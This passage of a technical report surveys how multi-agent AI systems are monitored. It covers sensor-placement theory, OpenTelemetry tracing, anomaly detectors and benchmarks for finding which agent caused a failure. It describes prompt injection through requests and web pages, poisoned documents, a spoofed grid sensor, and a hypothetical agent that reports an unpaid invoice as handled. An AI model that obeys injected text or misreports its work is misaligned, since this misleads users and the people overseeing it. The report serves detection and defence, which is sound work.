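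Nonlinear effects can also help. If *x*c′ is *x*a + *x*b + 0.1 *x*a *x*b, the two cases above give 4.3 and 4.4 instead of being identical. Angulo, Aparicio and Moog (2018), in *Structural accessibility and structural observability of nonlinear networked systems*, proved that one sensor per root group is enough for almost all nonlinear systems with a given diagram. But their result is local. Near almost every state, it guarantees that the readings distinguish that state from others close to it, but not from distant ones. It also does not establish how large the difference in the readings will be, and a sensor accurate only to 0.5 could not reliably distinguish 4.3 from 4.4.

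### The drawbacks of using few sensors

Nonlinear links can also hide information. *A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (Letellier, Sendiña-Nadal and Aguirre, 2018) illustrates this with the Rössler system, a standard model of chaos with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*. All three form one group, so the rule allows a sensor on any of them. But *x* affects *z* only through the product *zx*, so when *z* is zero, a sensor on *z* gives no information about the rest of the system. A sensor on *y* does not have this problem. Software can have similar links. If a website serves pages from a cache, monitoring the website gives no information about the database behind it until the website needs a page that the cache lacks.

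Letellier and colleagues therefore delete the nonlinear links from the diagram before looking for root groups. They compared both versions of the rule with exact calculations for four models.

| Variables in the model | Sensors by the original rule | Sensors by the revised rule | Sensors needed for full observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

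This doesn't contradict the proof by Angulo and colleagues, because "full observability" here means that the sensors suffice at every state, while the proof allows exceptions. The stricter standard seems better for monitoring, since a fault may push the system into a state where the sensors don't suffice. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018) adds that a diagram that ignores the type of link cannot show whether a system is easy to observe or barely observable.

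Even away from blind spots, a minimum set of sensors can produce bad estimates. *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (Haber, Molnar and Motter, 2017) simulated four masses joined by springs. The masses form a single root group, so one sensor should be enough, but the estimates succeeded only when at least two masses had sensors. The best placement also depended on physical details such as spring stiffness, even though the diagram stayed the same.

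They also found that using fewer sensors requires a longer record. Finding *n* unknowns with *r* sensors takes at least *n*/*r* rounds of readings. In their model of burning natural gas, which has 53 chemicals, one sensor would need at least 53 rounds, while 53 sensors could need only one. This weakens the objection, because strong dependence makes it possible to use few sensors, but if the coupling is also tight, there may be no time to collect the readings.

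The simulations by Haber and colleagues had no measurement noise, so reading a real system would probably be harder. Liu and colleagues expected noise to increase the number of sensors needed, but could not say by how much.

A minimum set also has no spare sensors. *Minimum Sensor Placement for Robust Observability of Structured Complex Networks* (2015) suggests a simple remedy: installing two minimum sets that share no sensors, though this usually takes more sensors than necessary. The problem is clearest in power grids, where a sensor at one point reveals the voltage there and at all neighbouring points. Yang, Wang and Motter (2012), in *Network Observability Transitions*, found that large parts of a grid become observable with fewer sensors when the grid has more connections. Their sensor placement for the grid of eastern North America also kept working after planned changes to nearly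 10 percent of the grid's nodes. But an attacker could break the observed area into isolated parts by disabling a few well-chosen sensors.

Using few sensors also requires more computation, because the program that works out the unmeasured variables, called an estimator, has to simulate them as it runs. Montanari and colleagues note that with a minimum set of sensors, the estimator is roughly as large as the network itself. Some of the money saved on sensors would therefore be spent on running the estimator.

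### Estimating only the variables that matter

Operators rarely need to know every variable in a system. A system is functionally observable if its sensor readings are enough to determine a chosen set of target variables, whether or not they determine the rest. Montanari and colleagues start from an extension of Kálmán's rank test, which adds the targets, as the rows of a matrix *F*, to the test's stacked matrix. If the rank stays the same, the targets add no new information, so the readings already determine them.

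They translate this into two conditions on the diagram. Each target must affect some sensor, directly or through other variables. No target may belong to a set of variables that the sensors cannot tell apart, such as *x*a and *x*b.

Monitoring only selected targets can require far fewer sensors than monitoring the whole system. In the metabolic networks studied, full observability requires sensors on 8 to 16 percent of the chemicals. If the targets are a random 1 percent of the chemicals, sensors on 0.17 to 0.24 percent of all chemicals are enough, or about two sensors for ten targets in a network of 1,000 chemicals. A single well-placed sensor could in principle reveal any of 78 to 85 percent of the chemicals.

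The estimator usually shrinks too, though more coupling can make it larger. In one example with ten variables, two sensors and one target, the estimator needs to track only two variables, compared with eight for a full estimator. If one of the sensors is removed, it must track seven. If both sensors stay but links are added so that all the variables affect one another, it must track five. More coupling can therefore reduce the number of sensors a system needs but increase the computation. The effect depends on the pattern of links. In larger random networks, the estimators were smaller when the links formed tight clusters.

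Montanari and colleagues also used coupling to check the sensors. They simulated a power grid with 118 connection points and sensors at 18 of them. Just as a small disturbance hit the grid, an attacker replaced one sensor's data with a copy of the readings from a neighbouring point. Data from the other sensors was enough to estimate the correct readings, and the mismatch became statistically clear after about a quarter of a second. If the parts of the grid had been independent, the other sensors could not have been used to detect the false data.

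In a second simulation, they estimated how an epidemic was developing in 15 US cities with poor testing, using death counts from four other cities. The estimates predicted the peak of infections more accurately than running the epidemic model from a guessed starting point. But in both tests, the estimator had a model of the system. The researchers found that their estimators tolerated some error in a linear model about as well as full estimators did, but noted that there is still no systematic theory of such errors.

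### What carries over to AI agents

Nobody has equations of this kind for AI agents. An agent's state includes a long and changing text, its output is partly random, and a small change in wording can change what it does next. If the diagram were complete, identifying the root groups among a company's agents would still show where sensors are necessary, but not that those sensors are sufficient.

The nearest evidence for systems with unknown equations comes from Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*. They simulated 17 processes, including epidemics, gene regulation and ecosystems, on 14 networks with between 62 and 11,558 nodes. They trained a program to estimate the state of every node from a few "sentinel" nodes, without giving it the equations or the network's structure. The number of sentinels was the natural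 logarithm of the number of nodes, rounded down, so the smallest network had four and the largest nine. The program's average error was about 3 percent of the full range of values.

A simple linear formula did almost as well as a neural network, which suggests that the method works because the nodes rise and fall together in only a few patterns. Coupling among the nodes helps create those patterns. The choice of sentinels mattered more than measurement noise. Randomly chosen sentinels sometimes failed badly, while accuracy declined gradually as the researchers added noise.

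This is encouraging, but it is still far from a method for monitoring agents. The program needed training records that covered every node, so it could work with fewer sensors only after a period of full coverage. It also estimated only the state a system settles into, whereas a monitor has to catch a fault while it is spreading. Programs trained on one process often failed on another, and each had an error of roughly 28 percent or more on at least one process. Masuda and colleagues leave open whether a trained program would work on a different network. This matters for agents because their network changes when they talk to different agents for a new task or when a fault breaks a link.

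Two other sources point to the same gap. *Input-Output Data-Driven Sensor Selection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), on machines whose equations are unknown, lists efficient sensor selection from data with a strict guarantee of observability as an open problem. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of methods for finding where a spread began, warns that rank tests for linear spreading do not show how many sensors random epidemics require in general. A false belief passing between agents is probably closer to a random epidemic than to a linear system.

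Looking for components that nothing else depends on still applies to AI agents. If an agent writes a report that no other agent reads, no other agent's behaviour will reveal that the report is wrong, so someone has to check the report itself. The final output of a chain is also a sensible place to check, because it depends on every earlier step, and most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant were discovered there. But whoever reads that output can miss a faulty step if the step produced plausible text.

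Functional observability also suggests starting with the question operators need answered. In the AI Village, they needed to know whether the contact list existed, not what each agent believed.

Tracing the false belief to its source would have been harder than checking the list. The agents' final messages could be identical whether one agent invented the claim or several made the same mistake independently, much as different values of *x*a and *x*b gave the same sum. Telling these cases apart would require a record of what each agent read and when.

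## Recording what passes between components

Engineers who run large websites keep this kind of record through distributed tracing, which reconstructs the history of a task from notes made by every component that worked on it. They developed the method for services that call one another over a network. It works for AI agents too, but agents also influence one another through shared memory, without any call between them.

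### How a trace is built

When a task arrives, the first component to handle it gives it a random identifier, called the trace ID. Each component then creates a record, called a span, for every step it takes. The span contains the trace ID, its own identifier, the identifier of the step that called it (its parent), the start and end times, and details such as which tool the component used.

When one component calls another, it sends the trace ID and its own span ID with the request, usually in a header, which is a line of extra information ahead of the main content. The receiver copies the trace ID into its own span and records the caller's span as the parent. All the components send their finished spans to a central store, which groups them by trace ID and links each one to its parent, so no component needs a record of the whole path. But if a component fails to pass the identifiers on,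 the steps after it end up in a separate trace.

Suppose a user asks for a program that downloads data from a public weather service. A planner gives part of the work to a search agent, which looks up how the service works, and part to a coding agent, which writes the program. The agents share a memory. The trace might look like this:

```
Trace A                                       seconds
1  invoke_agent planner                         0–40
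├─ 2   chat (draws up a plan)                   0–3
├─ 3   invoke_agent search                      3–14
│  ├─ 4   chat (chooses a query)                3–5
│  ├─ 5   execute_tool web_search               5–8
│  ├─ 6   chat (summarises the results)         8–13
│  └─ 7   create_memory (data format)          13–14
├─ 8   invoke_agent coding                     14–37
│  ├─ 9   search_memory                        14–15
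│  ├─ 10  chat (writes the program)            15–30
│  └─ 11  execute_tool run_tests               30–37
└─ 12  chat (writes the reply)                 37–40
```

Here *invoke_agent* marks a call to an agent, *chat* marks a call to a model, and *execute_tool* marks the use of a tool. The tree shows that the coding agent took 23 of the 40 seconds, 15 of them in a single model call. If the tests in span 11 had failed, an engineer could have followed the parent spans from 11 to 8 to 1 to see which component made each request. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes similarly structured traces from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot.

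### What the tree misses

Suppose the program passes its tests, but the weather service blocks it the next day because it sends 600 requests a minute and the service allows only 60.

In span 9 the coding agent read two entries from memory, the data format, which the search agent had just saved, and the limit of 600, which a different task (trace B) had saved a week earlier. Trace A includes the read of the limit but not the write, which has a different trace ID, so the engineer can see that the agent read the wrong number but not where it came from. Trace A also doesn't link span 7 to span 9, although information passed from one to the other, because the tree records only which step called which, and the search agent never called the coding agent.

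Span links repair this. A link is a reference from one span to another span that is not its parent. A span has at most one parent, but it can have any number of links, including links to other traces. For this to work, the memory service has to save the trace ID and span ID of each write with the entry, and return them whenever an agent reads it. Span 9 then carries two links:

- to trace A, span 7, which wrote the data format;
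- to trace B, span 6, which wrote the limit of 600.

The engineer follows the second link and finds that the search agent in trace B had read an outdated web page. Searching for every other span that links to the same write shows which tasks received the wrong limit.

A link shows that an agent received an entry, but not whether the entry influenced it. If the coding agent had restated the limit in its own words and saved that as a new entry, the next reader's link would lead only to the new entry. Links would narrow the engineer's search to what the coding agent had read before writing it, but they wouldn't identify the new entry as a restatement, so the engineer would have to guess which earlier entry was the source.

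### What to record where agents meet

| What passes between agents | What to record | What an engineer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Sender, receiver, text and time | Whether an agent invented a claim or repeated it |
| Tool calls | Arguments, result, errors and retries | Whether the tool failed or the agent misused it |
| Shared memory | Each read, write and deletion, with the entry and a link to its write | Where a false entry came from and who read it |
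| Versions | The exact model, prompt and agent version | Whether behaviour changed because someone changed the system |

A trace can easily miss retries. A service may refuse a request because it is too busy, then accept it on the second attempt. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, a developer's guide, warns that if the span covers only the second attempt, the trace shows one fast call and hides the delay. The span should cover the whole operation, including retries.

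Recording deletions matters as much as recording writes. Among the memory operations that Latitude, a monitoring vendor, accepts from its customers' agents, a deletion that doesn't specify a record erases the whole store. An agent may then give a poor answer only because another agent deleted the entry it was looking for.

A model's name may not identify its exact version. A program can request "gpt-4" and receive an answer from "gpt-4-0613", so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. Several versions of an agent can also run at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent plans research and creates other agents to search in parallel. Because these agents run for a long time, Anthropic moves users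 to a new version gradually while keeping the old one running. Small changes to the lead agent can also alter the other agents' behaviour unpredictably. If two similar tasks go differently during a changeover, an engineer needs the version on each span to know whether the update is a possible cause.

### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

Spans from different companies' software can be combined only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for telemetry. It extended the format to agents because some frameworks for building agents produced their own telemetry while others relied on outside tools, according to its *AI Agent Observability* (2025).

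The agent conventions define spans for creating an agent, calling one and using a tool. They also have fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation it belongs to, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) used. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, releases between versions 1.37 and 1.41 added spans for whole workflows and an event for recording the result of an evaluation. With this event, a grader's verdict can be stored in the same trace as the answer it concerns. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing requests to models, the conventions now also include memory operations.

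OpenTelemetry gives its agent conventions the status "Development", so names can still change. In May 2026 the project created a separate repository for them, which also covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. TrueFoundry found no official release from the new repository as of 21 August 2026, and on 4 December Holloran reported that everything in it was still marked Development.

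Software that already used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format unless someone switches it to the new one. A task that passes through both old and new software can therefore produce a trace that uses two sets of names.

Components can also record different quantities under the same field name. Model providers often cache text they have already processed. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached text, while Anthropic's excludes it. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 9,000 come from the cache, OpenAI's figure is 10,000 and Anthropic's is 1,000. Under the conventions, the field should contain the full 10,000, but a developer who copies each provider's figure into it will make one agent appear to use ten times as many input tokens as another doing the same work.

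Adoption is ahead of the standard, though uneven. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot produces full traces, OpenAI's coding agent Codex exports logs and measurements, and Anthropic's Claude Code exports both, plus traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from agents on its platform to customers' own monitoring tools. Adding telemetry to each new framework still takes engineers a lot of time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the code, an automatic checker compares the code's output with the conventions, and engineers then review the code.

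### Structure without content

By default, software that follows the conventions records that a message passed, how long it took and how many tokens it used, but not what it contained. Developers have to turn on recording of prompts, replies and tool arguments. Holloran gives good reasons for this default: prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring tools, and more people may have access to those tools than to the company's database. One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and put only a reference to it on the span.

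With the default settings, the trace in the weather example would show that the coding agent read from memory, but not the number 600. Someone could still follow the link to trace B if they had reason to suspect that entry.

Anthropic has found records of structure useful even without content. Users reported that its research agents were "not finding obvious information", and engineers could not tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into tool failures. The engineers found and fixed the causes by tracing every task in production. Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, but it leaves out the contents of individual conversations to protect users' privacy.

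It gives no figures for how often this worked, but its examples suggest where the limits are. Early versions sometimes created 50 agents for a simple question, which anyone could spot by counting spans. They also preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers, a problem that people noticed while testing the system and that a span count would not have revealed.

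### When every call succeeds and the answer is wrong

A span normally records an error when a call times out, crashes or returns an error code. When a search agent returns an outdated number, the call still completes normally, so the span records a success. A successful call in ordinary software can also return a wrong value, but a language model can produce a fluent wrong answer to almost any input, including a garbled one, as the invented "platform crisis" in Wu's assistant showed.

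In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answers their system classified as usable were correct. The system had an orchestrator that chose each action, a search agent and an agent that ran calculations. It attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and using tools, with a limit of eight steps per task. It produced an answer it classified as usable in 98 runs and failed to in 67. A model then graded 30 of the usable answers against the reference answers and marked only 12 correct.

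In one run, agents looking for a restaurant connected with a cooking award opened a shop's product page twice and then gave an answer. No tool had failed, but the answer had almost nothing in common with the text the agents had found.

#### Checking meaning

One way to catch such answers is to give a second model the question, the answer and the recorded evidence, and ask it whether the evidence supports the answer. Li, Yan and colleagues told the second model not to use its own knowledge, so that it would assess whether the evidence supported the answer rather than whether the answer was true.

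Text similarity is cheaper. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with related wording have vectors pointing in similar directions. It then compares each sentence of the answer with every piece of evidence and keeps the best score, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The study counted a sentence as supported if its best score was at least 0.65:

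support = supported sentences ÷ all sentences in the answer

If an answer has four sentences with best scores of 0.81, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.30, its support is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

Similarity is a rough guide. "The service allows 600 requests a minute" and "the service allows 60 requests a minute" would score as nearly identical because they differ in only one word. In the ten runs where the study used both methods, support and the judge's scores correlated at 0.43, which could be chance in so small a sample.

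Both methods also compare an answer only with the evidence the agents had, a weakness that matters more when agents are coupled. The coding agent's program agreed with the memory entry the agent had read, so a judge who saw that entry would have approved the program. To find the error, the judge would have had to check the entry against the weather service's current documentation.

#### Warnings during the run

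Li, Yan and colleagues also derived warnings from the trace while the agents were still working. The warnings, which need no extra model calls, covered repeated actions, alternation between the same two actions, searches that found nothing new, missing evidence and strings of tool errors. In one run, every individual call succeeded, but the warnings detected that the agents were stuck in a loop, searching for the same poem and reopening the same pages until the system stopped them.

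Of the 67 failed runs, 56 had at least one warning. In those 56, an average of 58.1 percent of the tokens came after the first warning, so stopping there could have saved a lot of computing. But the study's totals imply that 27 runs with warnings went on to produce usable answers.

| | Usable answer | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning | 27 | 56 |
| No warning | 71 | 11 |

Stopping every run at its first warning would have discarded more than a quarter of the usable answers, though many of those may have been wrong anyway. In one run, three calculations failed in a row, but the agents still reached an answer that their evidence supported fairly well. The paper therefore recommends using warnings to redirect the agents, not to stop them automatically.

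The study tested this on ten tasks of medium difficulty, requiring agents to vary their search after a loop warning and to open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight of the ten runs gave usable answers. Failed runs spent 30.4 percent of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 63.8 percent for medium tasks in the main experiment, but the 30.4 percent comes from a single run because only one failed run in the trial had a warning. The whole study used one configuration of agents and one set of questions, and it measured savings in tokens, not money or energy.

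### Learning what a normal run looks like

Rules like these catch only the patterns that someone thought to define. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application it monitors. It records when each agent starts and finishes, each model call and each tool use. From these records it extracts figures such as duration and token counts, along with vectors that represent the text the models wrote. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild the data from normal runs. If it rebuilds a new run badly, the run is probably unusual, and LumiMAS raises an alarm.

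The tests used seven applications, including a trip planner and a property adviser, and five kinds of fault. Two, invented facts and bias, came from the models themselves. The other three were attacks: malicious instructions in the user's request, malicious instructions on a web page, and false documents in a database that the agents consulted. Half the test runs were faulty. For comparison, Solomon and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judge each agent's input and output.

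| Fault | Caught by LumiMAS | False alarms, LumiMAS | Caught by GPT-4o | False alarms, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Instructions in the request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False documents in the database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision about a log and used no model tokens. The fastest method based on a language model took 8.4 seconds, and GPT-4o used between about 2,200 and 6,600 tokens per decision, depending on the fault. LumiMAS's detection delay is longer than 0.057 seconds because it also includes the time before the fault appears in the log. Training took about an hour on an ordinary processor, but some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool, require retraining.

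The judge evaluated one agent at a time and LumiMAS evaluated the whole run, but their methods were also quite different in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in their results came from including the interactions between agents.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in a test where half the runs are faulty. Averaged over all the test scenarios, LumiMAS caught 77 percent of faulty runs and raised an alarm on 27 percent of healthy ones. If only 1 run in 100 is faulty, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct alarms and 264 false ones. Solomon and colleagues pass each alarm to a language model that classifies the fault and can dismiss the alarm, which removed about 60 percent of the false alarms on average. That would still leave more than 100 false alarms, and each alarm would require a model call. They then use another model to try to identify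 the agent where the fault began, which is a harder problem.

LumiMAS did worst on the false documents, the fault closest to a false belief in shared memory. It raised alarms on a slightly larger share of healthy runs than of faulty ones. The running figures probably caused this, because an agent takes about as long to read a false document as a true one. A version that used only the text caught 71 percent of the faulty runs, with false alarms on 28 percent of the healthy ones, and GPT-4o did better. Detecting this kind of fault seems to require reading what the agents read. Software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions records that text only if a developer turns the recording on.

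## Finding the component that caused a failure

An alarm shows that a run has failed, but an engineer still has to work out what to repair. In a chain of agents, the component that reported an error is often not the one that caused the failure.

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives for 1,200 units at $5 each.

1. The reader copies the quantity as 12,000.
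2. The calculator multiplies 12,000 by $5 and gets $60,000. Its instructions also tell it to compare the quantity with the original order, but it skips that.
3. The payer submits $60,000, and the bank refuses the payment because the limit is $50,000.
4. The reporter tells the user that the agents have dealt with the invoice.

The company detects the failure a week later, when the supplier complains. An engineer reads the log and sees that the failure first appeared in step 3, where the bank refused the payment. But the payer worked correctly. The cause is the misreading in step 1, or arguably the skipped check in step 2. An engineer who stopped at step 3 might raise the payment limit, and the company would then pay ten times what it owed.

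Sometimes no agent caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to rule out the evaluator and the execution environment first, since a broken test can make an agent's correct work look like a mistake. The failure may also come from how two components interact, as it did when Wu's assistant went silent for 13 hours.

### What kind of failure, and which step

Two research projects from 2025 shaped most later work. One produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, divided into three groups: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and missing or incomplete verification. Examples include an agent ignoring another agent's input or repeating a step it has already done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST's dataset has 1,600 labelled runs.

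Three annotators who independently labelled the same 15 runs mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a MAST label describes a whole run, so it might record that nobody verified the invoice properly without identifying the step to fix.

The types of failure on the list also depend on how the agents are coupled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of MAST's failure types, such as a conversation that resets, do not arise, but new ones do, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

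The other project produced Who&When, a benchmark for locating faults in 184 failed runs. The 126 runs from systems that a program assembled for the task average 8.7 steps, and the 58 from systems that people designed average 51.6. Experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest erroneous step that plays a decisive role in the final failure. In the invoice example, this is step 1.

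The first results were poor. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the original step accuracies were 25.5 percent for the program-assembled systems and 8.8 percent for the hand-built ones. They calculate that always naming the last step would be right in about 12 percent of the hand-built runs.

### Reading the log

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the task and the whole log and ask which step went wrong. The model needs to read the log only once. It is usually better at identifying the right agent than the right step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

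A second method gives the model the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, stopping at the first step the model labels a decisive error. If a log has 50 steps of 200 tokens each, reading it once takes 10,000 tokens, while checking every step this way takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000. The model also has to judge each step without the later ones, so it may label an error decisive even though another agent later corrected it.

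In a third method, the model decides whether the error is in the first or second half of the log, then divides that half again, until one step remains. It reads less than twice the log's length in total, since for a log of length 10,000, the sum 10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 + … never reaches 20,000. But the model cannot recover from a wrong decision. A log of 8 steps needs three decisions. If each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51 percent. For a log of 128 steps, which needs seven decisions, the probability is 21 percent.

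Luo and colleagues reran these methods with current models. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Who&When and LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The last row shows results for their own method.

| Method | Tokens per run, Who&When | Exact step found | Tokens per run, LongRCA | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 8,400 | 17.4% | 52,800 | 1.4% |
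| Step by step | 111,100 | 28.8% | 950,000 | 7.6% |
| By halves | 14,700 | 7.1% | 130,400 | 0.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 6,900 | 44.6% | 22,400 | 21.8% |

The ranking of the first three methods depends a lot on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, halving found the step in 28.3 percent of the Who&When runs. That was nearly as many as going step by step, at half the cost.

#### Following what passed between agents

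The methods that do best in 2026 use the couplings between agents as evidence. The program by Luo and colleagues starts from the final result and works backwards, looking for handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in earlier steps. In the invoice example, the figure of 12,000 would lead it from the calculator to the reader. It then gives a model those steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest, and asks it to identify the faulty step in a single call. Leaving out unrelated steps saves tokens. But the model can choose only among the steps the program selected, so the method will miss a faulty step if nothing in the record links it to the result.

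*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the log into a diagram of what each agent received, produced and passed on. A second model picks a suspected step from the diagram and switches to an earlier one only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. This uses more tokens than reading the log once, but it helps most when a symptom appears far from its origin. With the older model Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on errors at step 5 or later rose from 10.8 to 40.5 percent.

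Much of the benefit came from simple changes. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised Sonnet 4's accuracy on the program-assembled runs from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. The same change raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy only from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, presumably because the newer model can already identify this structure in a plain log.

These are some of the strongest 2026 results on Who&When. RAFFLES is an earlier method that uses several rounds of analysis. Luo and colleagues reran it with a newer model.

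| Method and model | Model told the right answer to the task? | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | No | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| RAFFLES, Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65.1% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.2% |

No method scores highest on every test. Bakish and colleagues list an older method, FAMAS, that found the exact step in 41.4 percent of the hand-built runs but only 23.8 percent of the others. There were 58 hand-built runs, so the gap between 41.4 and 36.2 percent is three runs.

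A model can now find the exact step in about half of short runs and a third of longer ones. On LongRCA, the best exact score was 23.6 percent, and that method came within five steps of the labelled one only 36 percent of the time. Near misses are common in short logs, but they narrow the search less than they seem to. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps in 84 percent of the program-assembled runs, but those runs have fewer than nine steps on average, and a window of three steps either side covers up to seven.

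### Whether there is one right answer

Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. Three experts recruited by In and colleagues examined every step of 289 failed runs and marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps. One expected the agents to start by searching the web, while the other thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

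Experts might disagree less about Who&When's question, which asks for the single decisive step. These experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement. But a method that attributes the failure to the calculator's skipped check gets no credit on Who&When if the labeled component is the reader, although a developer might find either answer useful.

In and colleagues conclude that the reported weakness of language models at this task comes from benchmarks that accept only one answer. Their results support this only in part. They had each model examine a run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model identified them as the cause, and scored how well the ranking matched the experts'. On the hand-built systems, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.13. Combining models from different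 companies raised the score to about 0.5, so much of the weakness still comes from the models themselves.

Expert labels are also expensive. A hand-built run took each expert about 31 minutes, and the whole set took about 346 hours.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, avoids much of this problem by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects an error, so the builders know where the fault began. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on 1,750 of the benchmark's multi-agent runs, because attribution on single-agent runs is already "nearly saturated". This is fairly direct evidence that interactions between agents account for much of the task's difficulty. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's runs have several acceptable answers, even though the injection point is known.

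### Why a complete log may not be enough

Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure from outputs alone in at least 21 percent of its runs. It introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes the inputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5 percent from using TraceElephant's full traces. These results are a reason to record what passes between components.

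A sceptic can object that even a perfect log shows only what happened. Blaming the reader for the failed payment assumes that the payment would have gone through if the reader had copied 1,200, and no log can show that because it didn't happen. Several explanations may fit the same record, as with the unknown disturbance in the earlier two-component system.

To test whether a suspect step mattered, an engineer restores the system to its state just after that step, replaces the step's output with a corrected one, and lets the agents continue. If the outcome changes, the step mattered. TraceElephant provides an environment for each trace so that researchers can rerun it this way.

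Random model output complicates this. Suppose that with the error left in place, the agents would still succeed in 30 percent of reruns, because the calculator sometimes checks the order. One successful rerun after a correction is then weak evidence, since it had a 30 percent chance of happening anyway. If eight of ten corrected reruns succeed, luck is an unlikely explanation, because ten uncorrected reruns would do that well only about 0.2 percent of the time. But the engineer also needs uncorrected reruns to measure the 30 percent baseline. Testing five suspect steps with ten reruns of each kind takes 100 reruns. The engineer has to restore the files and databases for each one, and can't reverse a payment that was actually sent.

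Reruns can fail to identify a single cause even when chance doesn't affect the results. If the reader had also copied the wrong account number, correcting only that number or only the quantity would not fix the payment. Testing one correction at a time would wrongly suggest that neither error mattered. In other cases, reruns show that more than one step mattered. Correcting the reader's figure would prevent the failure, and so would making the calculator do its check. Investigators would then choose between the two steps by the convention of blaming the earliest.

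#### Failures with no decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, where success depends on the final state of a database. To avoid randomness, they replayed the agents' recorded actions instead of running the models again. After each change to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. The first change that made the goal unreachable was the decisive step.

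Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1 percent, had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible. The share varied from 0 to 87.4 percent across the agents and tasks examined.

When a run has no decisive step, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On three of the test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67 and 96 percent of the time, more often than any method tested. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a method can find causes. Who&When has less of this problem. Its best fixed rule, always naming the first step, is right on only 15.9 percent of the program-assembled runs, so methods that score above 50 percent must be using information from the log.

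Their test also checks whether the agent could still have succeeded, which is a stricter question than the one engineers usually ask. Repeated runs with a live model would show whether an earlier change made success more likely. An agent that gives up because of a confusing message has not made the goal unreachable, but rewriting the message might fix the problem.

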